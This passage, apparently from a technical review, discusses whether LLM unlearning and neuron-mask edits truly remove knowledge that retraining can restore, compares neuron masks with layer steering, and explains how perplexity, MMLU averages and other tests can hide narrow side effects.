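A model can score low on a skill immediately after an edit and still retain it. According to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), Lo and colleagues (2024) found that models quickly recovered after researchers removed neurons, because other neurons with similar meanings took over. The paper also describes experiments by Deeb and Roger (2024) in which training a model on some facts restored others it had supposedly forgotten. The training data did not contain the restored facts, so the model must have retained them in some form.

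*Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes some of these recoveries to "spurious unlearning neurons", which suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. The researchers retrained models on both private and harmless data and found that the hidden knowledge could return. Their method discourages such suppression during unlearning, and they report that its effects survived retraining better.

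A small mask may have few side effects partly because it blocks one route to an answer and leaves most of the knowledge in place. A fair comparison of two masks would therefore measure the target skill and other abilities immediately after the edit and again after the same amount of retraining.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) divides activations into dominant directions, along which they vary most, and minor ones. Earlier unlearning methods mainly changed the dominant directions, and retraining easily reversed those changes. The paper's new method mainly changes the minor directions. It preserved performance on unrelated tasks, and retraining restored less knowledge than with earlier methods on three datasets, including tests of hazardous biological and cyber knowledge. But these directions combine many units, so the result does not show that a neuron mask could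 achieve the same.

### Neuron masks and whole-layer steering

Layer steering adds a vector to the residual stream after a chosen layer. A neuron mask also shifts the residual stream, but by a different amount on each input:

shift from layer steering = s × u

shift from a neuron mask = Σ m_i (ĥ_i − h_i) v_i

Here u is a fixed direction and s is the strength. The first shift is the same on every input. When the mask silences neurons, the second shift is close to zero wherever those neurons are inactive, so masks have an advantage on unrelated text if the chosen neurons are usually inactive there.

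In Herring and colleagues' experiments, a mask of 0.1% of neurons kept average MMLU accuracy within one point of its original level, while layer steering at full strength reduced it to nearly zero. Full strength is an extreme setting, and the two methods may not affect the target equally at that strength. Layer steering can also have mild side effects. Pochinkov and Schoots cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues (2023) in which steering a model towards the concept of a wedding did not raise perplexity, although that target is much narrower than programming.

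Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, compared neurons with entries of the residual stream. They trained small bilingual models based on GPT-2, with English as the second language and one of 15 others as the first. They looked for units involved in English grammar and zeroed the top 5% in the attention and MLP blocks, 3,223 units in all. They measured the effect with BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

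Intervening on the selected units lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. Zeroing selected entries of the residual stream also lowered accuracy, but hardly more than zeroing random entries did. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily conclude that the selected entries were specific to grammar.

The comparison changed when each English sentence followed a translation into the model's first language. Zeroing the selected residual-stream entries then lowered accuracy by nearly 5%, more than zeroing the selected neurons did. Zeroing random entries also lowered accuracy more than it had without the translation. Issam and colleagues found that the units involved in grammar shift towards the last layers in this setting, and they suggest that too few layers remain after the edit to compensate for it.

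These experiments favour neurons as units for locating grammar when the prompt contains no translation. They are weaker evidence about side effects because the comparison uses only a grammar test.

### What the tests can miss

Tests can support a claim that an edit has few or no side effects only for what they measured. The table lists the main tests for the claims in this section.

| Study | Claim about side effects | Tests behind the claim |
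|---|---|---|
| *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* | Little damage to other domains | Short continuations in 46 tasks; one written answer |
| Pochinkov and Schoots | Little damage to general text at first | Next-token accuracy and perplexity |
| Li and colleagues | Less than a 10% loss for most skills | Other chosen skills or languages; MMLU |
| Herring and colleagues | General ability and fluency preserved | 1,000 MMLU questions; a count of repeated phrases |

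Perplexity averages over so many tokens that it can hide the loss of a rare ability. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the correct token from 90% to 0.9%, but only on one token in 10,000. The average negative log-likelihood rises by ln(100) / 10,000, or 0.00046, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.005. Namazifard and Galke also used perplexity to find that silencing culture neurons barely affected other cultures, so their finding has the same limitation.

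Counting repeated phrases detects a model that has started to loop, but not one that writes fluent nonsense. The rubber-band answer that was grammatical but got the physics wrong would probably pass this check, as would an invented quotation or a confident mistake in arithmetic.

Multiple-choice exams test knowledge more directly, but their averages can also hide a narrow loss. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If a model scores 65% in all of them and an edit lowers its score in one to 25%, the level expected from guessing, the average falls by only about 0.7 points. Reporting each subject separately would help, although a sample of 1,000 questions has only about 18 per subject.

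Short tests also poorly predict the quality of long answers, in which small errors accumulate. Suppose an edit lowers a model's chance of getting each step of a task right from 99.9% to 99.5%. A test of single steps would show a drop of 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. But in a 200-step task where errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chance of success falls from 82% to 37%. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes would do better, unless the edit also damaged that ability. Issam and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences but not whether it writes them.

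Testing each edit separately can also miss harm that appears only when edits are combined, because their masks may contain neurons that can replace one another. A developer might use one mask to remove a skill, another to change the model's style and a third to correct a language problem. In the small Llama models where Qin and colleagues found four critical units, masking any two did little harm, but masking all four destroyed the model. Two masks that each contained a different pair of those units would therefore pass separate tests but destroy the model when used together. Developers therefore need to repeat the side-effect tests with all the edits in place, and again whenever they add another.
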